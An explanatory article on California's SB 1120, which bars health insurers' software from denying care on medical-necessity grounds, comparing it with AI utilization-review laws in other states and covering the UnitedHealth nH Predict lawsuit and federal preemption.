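# California's SB 1120 and the Spread of State Laws on AI Denials in Health Insurance

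## What does California's SB 1120 require, and where did it come from?

California Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is a 2024 law on how health insurers may use artificial intelligence and other software when deciding whether to cover care. Only a licensed physician or another licensed clinician with the relevant competence may find that a treatment is not medically necessary. Software can be used in the review, but it cannot deny coverage on those grounds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024. Insurers have had to comply since 1 January 2025 (Yoo and Harned, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*). Legislators in other states have since taken up similar bills.

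State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote the bill, with Senator Susan Rubio as coauthor. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored it. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and campaigns for it. Open States' *Vote on SB 1120* (2024) shows that Senator Melissa Hurtado voted for the bill in the Senate Health Committee, but she was not an author or coauthor.

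### How an insurer turns down a request

Suppose a woman breaks her hip, and after surgery her physician wants her to spend three weeks in a rehabilitation facility. Her insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it will pay for the stay only if it approves it beforehand, so the physician sends in a request with her records. A reviewer at the insurer checks the request against clinical criteria and her condition to decide whether she needs the stay, the test known as medical necessity. The reviewer concludes that physical therapy at home would be enough, and the insurer refuses to pay for the facility. Insurance lawyers call this refusal an adverse determination. The insurer could also have approved one week and reviewed her case again on day seven, or reviewed the bill after the stay. Such checks, whether before, during or after treatment, are called utilization review.

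Before SB 1120, California already regulated how insurers review and deny requests for care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) restates those rules. Once an insurer has the information it needs, it normally must decide on planned or ongoing care within five business days, or within 72 hours if waiting would endanger the patient. A denial letter must give the clinical reasons, and the physician's copy must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. A patient who still disagrees can ask for an independent medical review.

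Insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down. Critics say that it delays treatment and that some patients give up on care after an improper denial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented both arguments alongside its discussion of AI in its analysis *SB 1120* (2024).

### The nH Predict lawsuit and Becker's reasons

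On 14 November 2023, plaintiffs brought a class action against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The suit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional federal insurance for older Americans, and a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care she will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

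The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it. UnitedHealth denies any use of the program, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The "90% error rate" that circulates online also comes from the complaint, in which the plaintiffs claim that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. But Potter reports that, according to the same complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, and there is no reason to think that so small a group resembles everyone else. The figure is a reversal rate among contested denials and doesn't show how often the program is wrong.

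The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the suit as background to the bill. Senator Josh Becker's office had earlier given Senate staff a news article about a class action and another about physicians who "rubber stamped" a computer's decisions. In his office's press release, *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, Becker argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and can make erroneous or biased decisions. Emergency physician Anna Yap presented the sponsor's argument about oversight at the April 2024 hearing, pointing out that the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the AI models physicians use to detect disease, while insurers' tools get no such scrutiny (California Medical Association, *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024).

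The lawsuit explains SB 1120's timing better than its wording, part of which was borrowed from federal sources. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that an algorithm may assist with coverage decisions but must not base them on a larger dataset instead of the individual patient's history. The medical association wrote that the bill "adopts federal guidance". Senate staff also summarized federal principles for trustworthy AI, one of which is that data should not be used beyond its "intended and stated use". SB 1120 has almost the same phrase. Similar language in a later bill from another state may therefore come from these federal sources rather than from California.

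In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two contract claims in the suit go ahead and dismissed the other five, because federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override any state law except those on licensing and solvency. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. On its face, the same federal clause keeps SB 1120 from applying to Medicare Advantage, the kind of plan that made nH Predict notorious. In 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on policies, training and governance, but let it withhold the source code, the underlying data and the embedded medical guidelines, according to Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. UnitedHealth was still defending the case in late September 2026.

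### From supervision to a ban

Becker introduced the bill on 13 February 2024 in a much milder form. The drafts and staff analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024) show that the first version only required a licensed physician to "supervise" AI tools that inform coverage decisions. Insurers objected that the word was undefined and suggested "monitor". In April Becker dropped the supervision sentence, which left a list of standards for the tools and a rule that only a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting physician could deny a request.

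Three insurers' associations, including the national group America's Health Insurance Plans, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its synopsis that they wanted to remove the requirement that a clinician have final approval. But in their joint letter, which the committee reprinted a few pages later, the associations objected to the specialty rule, which they thought would shrink the pool of reviewers and raise costs. They also wrote that insurers do not use such tools in isolation and that existing law already requires a competent professional to do the review. However, they asked the legislature to strike a whole paragraph that seems to have contained both the specialty rule and the clinician rule, which would explain the committee's broader summary.

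In June, the Assembly Health Committee recommended deleting the specialty rule, and the insurers got the change they had argued for. By 28 August, Senate staff listed no opposition to the bill. The bill still required a human decision, and amendments in late August, days before the final votes, made that requirement stricter by expressly banning denials by software.

The Department of Finance was the only remaining opponent within the state government. It objected to the bill's cost, which the Department of Managed Health Care estimated at $2.44 million in 2025–26, rising later to $3.51 million a year. The Senate Health Committee had approved the bill 11–0 and the full Senate 37–0. The Assembly passed it 76–0 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40–0 the next day.

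### The eleven requirements

SB 1120 amends two statutes in parallel. Section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code governs health care service plans, which the Department of Managed Health Care licenses, and section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code governs insurers under the Department of Insurance. The new matter in section 1367.01 is subdivision (k). It applies to any plan that uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity, or that works through a contractor who does. The California Legislature added a definition of artificial intelligence, but little turns on it, since a plain rule-based program is a software tool too. Under (k)(1) the plan must ensure that:

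- (A) the tool bases its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the requesting provider describes and other relevant information in the record, as applicable;
- (B) it does not base its determination solely on a group dataset;
- (C) its criteria and guidelines comply with state and federal law;
- (D) it does not supplant the decision-making of health care providers;
- (E) its use does not unlawfully discriminate, directly or indirectly;
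- (F) its application is fair and equitable, in line with any federal health department rules;
- (G) it is open to inspection by state regulators;
- (H) the plan's written policies disclose how the plan uses and oversees it;
- (I) the plan periodically reviews its performance, use and outcomes and revises it for accuracy and reliability;
- (J) patient data serves only its intended and stated purpose;
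- (K) the tool does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the patient.

Requirements (A) and (B) apply to the kind of program the Minnesota plaintiffs describe, one that predicts a patient's needs from what happened to other people. (B) alone would be easy to satisfy, because a tool that started from a group average and adjusted it for one line of the patient's chart would no longer rest "solely" on the group. Most of the protection therefore has to come from (A). The drafts listed protected traits, including expected length of life and quality of life, but the final text is less specific about discrimination and refers to existing law instead.

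Read literally, item (K) is absolute and does not define harm, so any tool that contributed to a wrongful denial might breach it. Item (H) requires less than the word "disclose" suggests. Anyone can ask for the plan's written policies, but nothing in subdivision (k) requires a plan to tell a patient that software played a part in their case.

### What the ban covers

Paragraph (k)(2) is separate from the list and overrides it. Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

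The ban covers denials "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". The words "in whole or in part" describe the reason for the denial, not how much of the decision the software made. Subdivision (a) uses the same phrase, without reference to software, to define which decisions the section governs. Suppose the insurer refuses the rehabilitation stay partly because the facility is outside its network and partly because it thinks the patient does not need the care. Medical necessity is then part of the reason, so software may not issue the refusal. If the only reason is that the patient's policy has lapsed, (k)(2) does not apply.

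So there is no threshold for the software's share. Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims*, an item that Becker's own website carries, got this wrong: it reported that insurers may no longer rely "solely" on AI to deny claims. That would be a sole-basis rule, which forbids an insurer to use AI output as the only ground for a denial and leaves it free to use the output as one ground among several. An insurer could meet such a rule by adding a second ground to the software's verdict. In California a second ground does not help, because a clinician has to make the finding. (The word "solely" does occur in the law, in requirement (B) on group datasets, and perhaps the confusion started there.)

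The ban still allows software to sort requests, summarize records and recommend a denial, as long as a clinician makes the decision. The legislature set no minimum time for the clinician's review. A physician who clicked through a queue of recommendations would violate the duty to review and consider each patient's circumstances, but a regulator would have to prove it. The law is less clear about automatic approvals. The ban mentions only denials, delays and modifications, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval could count as one. The narrower reading, which lets software approve requests, seems better because that sentence refers back to subdivision (e), which restricts only who may deny or modify a request.

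Subdivision (e) was already law before SB 1120. It provides that no "individual" other than a licensed physician or competent health professional may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. On the obvious reading, an insurer that let a program issue denials was already in breach, though a lawyer could have argued that a program is not an individual. SB 1120 rules out that argument by naming software, and it extends the restriction to delays. Its larger addition is probably (k)(1), because section 1367.01 previously had no standards written for the tools themselves and gave regulators no express right to inspect them.

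### Enforcement

The legislature added the new rules to an existing section of law, section 1367.01, so that section's penalties apply to them. The director of the Department of Managed Health Care may impose an administrative penalty for each failure to meet any of its requirements, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The section does not set the amount. A willful violation by a health care service plan is a crime under the state's 1975 act on such plans. The department must also check compliance during its periodic onsite surveys of each plan and discuss the results in its reports. For plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people on low incomes, subdivision (k) applies only to the extent that the state gets any federal approval it needs and keeps its federal funding.

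The two regulators planned for very different amounts of work. The Department of Managed Health Care expected to rewrite its survey methods and to send about twenty more cases a year to its enforcement office starting in the 2026–27 fiscal year. According to the estimates CalMatters reproduces, the Department of Insurance expected to spend $840 in the first year and $13,000 in the second.

The California Department of Insurance issued guidance on 5 May 2025. *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) is a five-page document that mostly restates the statute as lists of required and prohibited practices. It gives the ban twice, once without the words "in whole or in part", which fits the reading that those words don't soften the rule for software. Its main addition concerns discrimination. Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act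 treat utilization review software as a patient care decision support tool, so an insurer that receives federal money must keep checking for the risk that its software discriminates and reduce any risk it finds. The guidance repeats the statute's prohibitions on supplanting providers and causing harm without explaining what either would look like in practice.

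## Which states introduced or passed comparable bills?

By August 2026, at least thirteen states, including California, had passed laws limiting how health insurers use AI or similar software to deny care or reduce payment. Illinois passed its first in 2024, the same year as California. Four states followed in 2025 and seven more in 2026. Two of the thirteen are debatable examples. Arizona's law began as an AI bill, but the enacted text contains no reference to AI, and Indiana's law concerns how much an insurer pays a physician, not whether it covers the patient's care.

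### The four laws of 2025

Most lists for 2025 have the same four states: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. The American Medical Association listed them in *State Legislative Activity* (August 2025), and the Kansas Legislative Research Department did the same in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators.

Arizona's HB 2175 came first. State Representative Julie Willoughby, a Republican, sponsored it at the prompting of the state's physicians, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026). The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* (2025) records votes of 29–0 in the Senate and 53–1 on final passage in the House. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed the bill on 12 May 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026.

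Maryland's House of Delegates passed HB 820 by 135–0 and its Senate by 47–0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025). The governor approved the bill on 20 May 2025, and it took effect on 1 October.

One of the eighteen sections in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) deals with AI. Most of the others deal with prior authorization in general, and a few with coverage of genetic and other biomarker tests. The governor approved the bill on 4 June 2025, and the AI section came into force on 1 January 2026.

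Texas took the opposite approach with SB 815, a two-page bill almost entirely about automated decisions. It passed the Senate 30–0 and the House 116–13 (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 815*) and was signed on 20 June 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but it covers only health plans issued or renewed on or after 1 January 2026. A plan that last renewed in November 2025 therefore stayed under the old rules until November 2026.

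### Bills that failed or stalled

The fullest list of bills comes from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. On 27 October 2025, Public Citizen's *Tracker* had 57 entries from 26 states, including SB 1120 itself. Five had become law, governors had vetoed two, 28 had failed or their sponsors had withdrawn them, and 22 were still pending. (Two Massachusetts bills appear twice, because legislators reintroduced them that month under new numbers.)

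The count of 28 failed bills overstates the resistance to these laws. Six of the bills are from Texas, where legislators filed seven and passed one. Another two are from Maryland.

Public Citizen's tracker lists outcomes but not reasons, so it is often impossible to tell whether a bill met opposition or ran out of time. Florida's SB 794 failed, and the sponsor of HB 1555 withdrew it. Minnesota's SF 1856 and HF 2500 were introduced but did not advance. Nevada's governor vetoed SB 128. The tracker lists no Georgia bill for 2025, though Georgia passed a law in 2026.

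Rhode Island's SB 13 passed the Senate but died in the House. According to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the bill would have required regulators to collect data on insurers' use of AI. If so, it was considerably milder than California's ban. The sponsor, Democratic state senator Linda Ujifusa, told KFF Health News that insurers had opposed it and that there is "tremendous opposition" to anything that regulates prior authorization. The national insurers' association AHIP, which had also opposed an early form of SB 1120, wrote a letter criticizing SB 13 and asking for "balanced policies that promote innovation while protecting patients".

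A stalled bill can still pass. Washington's SB 5395 was among the 22 bills pending in October 2025 and became law five months later. Alabama rejected three bills in 2025 and passed a different one in 2026.

### Why the counts disagree

The counts differ partly because they include different kinds of bills. The American Medical Association's August 2025 figure of more than 250 bills covers any use of AI in health care, including therapy chatbots and physicians' own diagnostic software. When Public Citizen launched its tracker, it counted only bills on coverage decisions and found 53 in 25 states. The launch announcement is undated, but it reports five enacted laws, so it was published after Texas signed its law in June 2025.

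The lists of enacted laws disagree for other reasons. Pluribus News, in *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*, added Connecticut to the four states that enacted laws in 2025, presumably because of SB 10, a broad health insurance bill. An analysis on LegiPlex (2025) shows that the committee version dealt with insurers using AI instead of a clinician to review adverse determinations. But the Senate removed the AI provisions before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates*.

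The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* (2025) summarizes the enacted version section by section. It covers mental health benefits, rules that make patients try cheaper drugs first, premium increases, anesthesia and hospital fees, but not AI, so Connecticut does not belong on the list. The mistake may come from an out-of-date summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, which still includes the AI ban in its description of the signed bill.

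The law firm Cooley counts North Dakota and Indiana as well. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2280* (2025) requires a licensed physician or pharmacist to make every adverse determination, but it does not mention AI or algorithms. The Senate passed it 43–3 and the House 93–0. The governor signed it on 21 April 2025, according to the legislative record in Plural's *SB 2280* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It may appear on lists of AI laws because of news coverage such as Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care*, which presented the physician requirement as a check on algorithms.

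That description isn't wrong, since a program cannot hold a medical license. But it makes it hard to justify counting Arizona and leaving out North Dakota. The version of HB 2175 that first passed the Arizona House opened with "artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim" (Arizona Legislature, *House Bill 2175*, 2025). The Senate replaced that text, and the enacted law requires a medical director to personally review each denial, whatever produced the recommendation. The only reason to count Arizona alone is that its law began as an AI bill. A strict list of AI laws would leave out both states, while a list of laws requiring a clinician to make or review every denial would include both, along with older laws such as the one California had before SB 1120.

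Indiana's 2025 entry is probably the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 480* (2025), another general reform of prior authorization, in force since 1 July 2025. It defines in detail which clinicians count as a physician's peers, and its first 22 sections contain nothing on AI. There seems to be no good reason to list it as an AI law, though this is less clear than in North Dakota's case. Indiana did pass an explicit AI rule in 2026.

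A later count by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, omits Arizona. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) maps nine states with relevant laws as of 28 April 2026. Digital Health Insights lists them in *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026): Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. KFF does not explain why it omits Arizona, but the likely reason is that Arizona's law does not mention AI.

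People who say half the states have acted are usually counting guidance as well as laws. KFF found that by early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance modeled on a 2023 bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate. The bulletin reminds insurers of all kinds that existing law applies when they use AI. The American Medical Association points out that such bulletins are not enforceable as law.

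### The laws of 2026

The pace picked up in 2026. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states with new laws on AI in coverage decisions: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The lawyers Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan give enactment dates for most of them in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), and HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026) gives the date for Illinois.

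| State | Bill | Enacted | Takes effect | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | HB 1271 | 4 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Downcoding |
| Utah | SB 319 | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Prior authorization |
| Washington | SB 5395 | 26 March 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Prior authorization |
| Alabama | SB 63 | 17 April 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Prior authorization |
| Maryland | HB 1563 | 28 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Reporting of denials |
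| Georgia | SB 444 | 5 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Coverage decisions |
| Illinois | SB 3114 | 10 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Downcoding |
| Colorado | HB 1139 | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Utilization review |
| Iowa | HF 2635 | 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Prior authorization |

The Georgia bill's number is uncertain because RISE Health gives it as SB 444 and Silverboard and colleagues give it as SB 544. As of early December 2026, the laws in Colorado, Georgia, Illinois and Utah had not yet taken effect.

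Indiana and Illinois addressed a different problem from California's. Their laws concern downcoding, in which an insurer changes a physician's billing code to one that pays less, such as from a long, complicated visit to a simple one. The patient has already had the care, so the dispute is over the physician's payment. Indiana's HB 1271 bars insurers from downcoding based on AI alone, without human review, and the Indiana State Medical Association's *New Indiana health care laws took effect July 1* presents it as a protection for physicians. RISE Health includes the Illinois downcoding law among its seven but lists Indiana's separately, and that alone can make two counts differ by one.

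Maryland's HB 1563 builds on the state's 2025 law and lets the insurance commissioner investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly. RISE Health also reported in mid-2026 that bills in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma were pending.

### Support from both parties

These laws have drawn support from both parties. Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led Maryland passed theirs within weeks of each other. Only fourteen legislators across Arizona, Maryland and Texas voted against the 2025 laws on final passage, thirteen of them in the Texas House. KFF Health News reported that a North Carolina bill to stop insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a decision drew significant interest from Republicans.

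Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" after his state's 2025 bills failed. It would restrict the use of AI in processing insurance claims and let a state regulator inspect the algorithms. California's Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 1120, vetoed a broader bill that would have made insurers disclose their use of AI to patients on request. Polling suggests the issue appeals to both parties because their voters share a concern about AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

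Insurers are the more consistent opponents. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP wants a single national policy instead.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal law already limits every law on this list through preemption, which means that it can displace state law. The federal statute ERISA exempts self-insured plans, in which the employer pays claims from its own money, from most state insurance rules. A Texan whose employer self-insures therefore probably gets no protection from SB 815. KFF notes that most workers with coverage through an employer are in a self-insured plan.

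In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of that year's budget bill, but the final law did not include it.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "excessive" regulation. The order exempts some laws, including those that protect children. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to preempt state laws generally belongs to Congress and that a suit against the order would very likely succeed.

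The administration's 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommends that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states free to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. According to KFF, the framework has no recommendations specific to health care or insurance claims. SB 1120 could be preempted or left in force. It protects patients, and states have long regulated insurance, but it is not a general law, since part of it sets rules specifically for AI. Arizona's law might be safer because it regulates what a medical director must do and doesn't mention software, which also seems to be why KFF left it off the map.

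Congress has twice considered a ban on state AI laws without passing one, KFF Health News reported in early 2026. In late May, Silverboard and colleagues wrote that Congress had not yet passed any significant legislation on AI in health care. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, doubts that preemption would bring the national standard insurers say they want. He told KFF Health News that the real choice for now is whether regulation should be "state or not at all".

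## How do the other states' texts differ from California's?

Of the four laws passed in 2025, only Maryland's is structured like SB 1120, with a list of standards for the software and a separate ban on denials by software. Nebraska's law forbids insurers from relying on an algorithm alone. Texas's ban may be stricter than California's. Arizona's law places a duty on the insurer's medical director and does not mention software.

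| State | Who must decide | What software may not do | Information it must use | Disclosure and reporting | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or competent licensed clinician, after considering the patient's history | Deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity | The patient's history and circumstances, not solely a group dataset | Written policies, available on request | State regulators may inspect the tool |
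| Maryland | A licensed physician, or a panel that includes one (under older law) | Deny, delay or modify care | The patient's history, circumstances or record, not solely a group dataset | Quarterly report on whether software played a part in denials | Insurance commissioner may inspect the tool |
| Nebraska | For prior authorization, a physician or in some cases a clinical peer | Be the sole basis for a denial, delay or modification | No rule | Use of AI disclosed to the regulator, network providers, patients and the public | Department of Insurance may audit at any time |
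| Texas | Not stated in SB 815 | Make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" | No rule | Nothing specific to software | Insurance commissioner may audit at any time |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Not mentioned, but the director may not rely solely on any other source | No rule | None in HB 2175 | None in HB 2175 |

### How much of the decision software may make

Maryland, like California, lets software recommend a denial but not issue one. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) provides in a single sentence that a software tool "may not deny, delay or modify health care services". The Senate passed the House's text unchanged, according to the bill history in Plural's *HB 820* (2025). Unlike California's ban, Maryland's is not limited to denials based at least partly on medical necessity. The difference is probably small in practice, because the whole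 section of the Maryland bill concerns tools that insurers use for utilization review.

Under Nebraska's sole-basis rule, an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" may not be the only basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The act does not define the term, so an insurer could argue that the rule does not cover a simple program that checks diagnosis codes against a list. However, another section requires a physician, or a clinical peer if the requesting provider is not a physician, to make every adverse determination on prior authorization. Nebraska is therefore closer to California on prior authorization than its AI section suggests. For reviews after treatment, the act imposes only the sole-basis rule.

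The Texas Legislature barred utilization review agents, who review requests for health plans, from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". "Wholly or partly" describes how much of the decision the software makes, while California's similar phrase, "in whole or in part", describes the reason for the denial.

Under Texas's law, it is unclear whether a recommendation counts as making part of a decision. The bill as introduced only barred insurers from using software as the sole basis for a denial. The committee's text banned using software "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The final law has only the verb "make", which suggests that legislators meant to allow recommendations. But its definition of an automated decision system still includes software that merely suggests a conclusion. It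 also has an exception for administrative support and fraud detection, which insurers would hardly need if the ban covered only fully automatic denials. A middle reading seems best, in which insurers may not use software to settle any element of the decision, such as whether a patient can walk unaided, even if a physician settles the rest.

### The reviewer and the patient's record

Maryland's bill relies on an older section of the state's insurance code to establish who can make adverse decisions. That section, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a licensed physician or a panel with at least one physician. The reviewer must be board certified or eligible in the same specialty as the treatment and have actual clinical experience of it. Maryland is stricter than California on this point, because California's insurers successfully argued for removing a similar specialty rule from SB 1120.

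Texas's SB 815 does not specify who must decide on a coverage request. The introduced version reserved the decision for a physician or licensed provider, and the committee version had a similar sentence, but the final law has neither. The rules on who must review a request are elsewhere in the state's insurance code.

Maryland is also the only one of the four with rules on what the software must consider. Its eleven standards closely match California's, including the requirement that the tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm". However, California lists three kinds of patient information that the tool must use "as applicable", while Maryland joins them with "or", so a tool that used only the requesting physician's description might comply with Maryland's law. Maryland also requires insurers to review the tool's performance at least every quarter, while California requires review only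 "periodically".

The new laws in Nebraska, Texas and Arizona do not ban predicting a patient's needs from other patients' data. An insurer there could use a program like the one the UnitedHealth plaintiffs describe, as long as it followed the state's other rules in reaching a denial.

### What regulators and patients learn

California requires insurers to describe their software in written policies. Maryland also requires each insurer to report its adverse decisions to the insurance commissioner every quarter, including the type of service and whether software was used in making the decision. The commissioner compiles an annual summary for the governor and the legislature. The new form applied from the report due on 30 January 2026 and also breaks denials down by zip code, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. This should show regulators which insurers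 use software in their denials, but not what the software recommended. An insurer that ran every request through a program would report "yes" for every denial, whatever the program had recommended.

Nebraska's disclosure rule reaches more people. An insurer's review agent must tell the state, every provider in its network and every patient that it uses AI in utilization review, and must post this on its website. Because the notice is general, a patient who receives a denial still may not know whether an algorithm contributed to it. Texas has no disclosure rule for software, but SB 815 requires every denial notice to include both a description of the screening criteria and their source, where the old wording accepted either.

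### How Arizona's AI bill became a rule for medical directors

The text that the Arizona House first passed banned AI denials based on medical necessity, experimental status or "any other reason that involves the use of medical ...". It also required a health care provider to review each case individually.

The Senate then considered a "strike everything" amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. Graver (2025) summarized it for the Finance Committee on 31 March 2025 in *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2175, relating to prior authorization; claims*. The amendment dropped the AI ban and required a medical director or other provider to review each denial individually, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source.

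The enacted law is narrower still, because the Arizona Legislature gave the duty to the medical director alone and limited it to denials for medical necessity. HB 2175 therefore does not cover an insurer's refusal of a treatment as experimental, although the House version would have and the Texas law does. The Arizona law is broader in another way. "Any other source" includes recommendations from a nurse or an outside contractor as well as from a program, and an insurer cannot escape the rule by arguing that its software is not really AI.

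The Arizona Medical Association still presented the result as an AI law. In *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025), it announced that the law prohibits insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker, which is a fair description of the law's effect but not of its wording.

### The 2026 laws

Alabama, Washington and, to some extent, Colorado repeat California's list of requirements. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires insurers that use AI in prior authorization to consider the same three kinds of patient information. It also has rules on discrimination, periodic review and patient data, and allows only a licensed physician or other competent professional to issue denials. Its rule on group datasets is stricter than California's because it drops the word "solely". But an insurer can satisfy all these requirements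 with a signed attestation, based on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and its vendors. The state can fine an insurer only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, and the maximum fine is $5,000.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) contains eight standards close to California's and the same requirement that the clinician decide by "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation and the patient's history. It omits California's rule against causing harm. Washington's commissioner may audit an insurer's policies for using AI, while California's regulators may inspect the tool itself. Washington also expressly lets algorithms approve requests, which California's law left unclear. Colorado requires a qualified person to review a request before it is denied and sets standards for the AI system. Its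 law covers insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and several other kinds of organization, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026).

Other states used shorter rules. Utah's resembles Arizona's in that reviewers must reach their own medical judgment and cannot base a denial solely on a recommendation from software or a colleague. Iowa lets AI do the initial review but not serve as the sole basis for a denial, and Georgia requires a clinical peer to take part in the review. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares these texts and adds that Washington's insurers must report the percentage of their prior authorization denials made with help from AI. Dankwa's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) explains that Indiana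 goes further, requiring insurers to disclose whenever they use AI to deny prior authorization. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) also lists a Minnesota law with human review and disclosure rules, effective 25 August 2026, which would make Minnesota the fourteenth state.

### One denial under five laws

In the earlier example of the woman with the broken hip, her insurer's software flags her three-week rehabilitation stay as unnecessary. The medical director, a licensed physician, sees the flag in a queue and signs the denial after a few seconds without opening her record. In this example, state law governs her plan and all five laws are in force.

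In California, the insurer has broken the law because the director did not look at the patient's history, her circumstances or her own physician's recommendation. Paragraph (k)(2) requires the physician to review and consider all three.

Arizona's law is just as clear, and it applies even though it doesn't mention software. The director did not exercise "independent medical judgment" and relied solely on the software's recommendation.

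The insurer probably broke Texas's law. If a recommendation counts as partly making the decision, the insurer would have broken the law even if the director had spent an hour on the case. Under the middle reading, the software settled whether she needed the stay, which was the entire decision. The insurer's best defense is that only the director "made" the determination, because only the director could sign it.

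A violation would be harder to prove in Maryland, even though its law looks most like California's. The software did not formally deny anything, and HB 820 lacks California's sentence on reviewing and considering the patient's history. A regulator would have to argue that the software had replaced the physician's role in the decision, which the fourth standard on Maryland's list forbids. The older specialty rule might be easier to use. If the director had trained as a pediatrician, for example, the denial would be unlawful however long the review took.

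Nebraska's law gives the patient the least protection at this stage. A physician made the determination, as the act requires, and the insurer would argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis for it. The state could make the better argument that agreeing without looking at anything adds no basis, but it would need evidence of what the physician did. The patient's position improves if she appeals, because a different physician must then consider her relevant medical records.

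### When the signature is a formality

All five laws depend on clinicians exercising their own judgment. If physicians sign whatever the software recommends, requiring a human decision may add little more than a signature. The reporting on Cigna's bulk denials made this a practical worry. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes in its coverage of the state laws that journalists at ProPublica and elsewhere have described algorithms that rapidly deny requests with limited physician review. Insurers deny that advanced AI systems automatically reject claims. Both accounts can be true, because denials aren't automatic if a physician approves them in a batch, and the program that prepared the batch need not be advanced.

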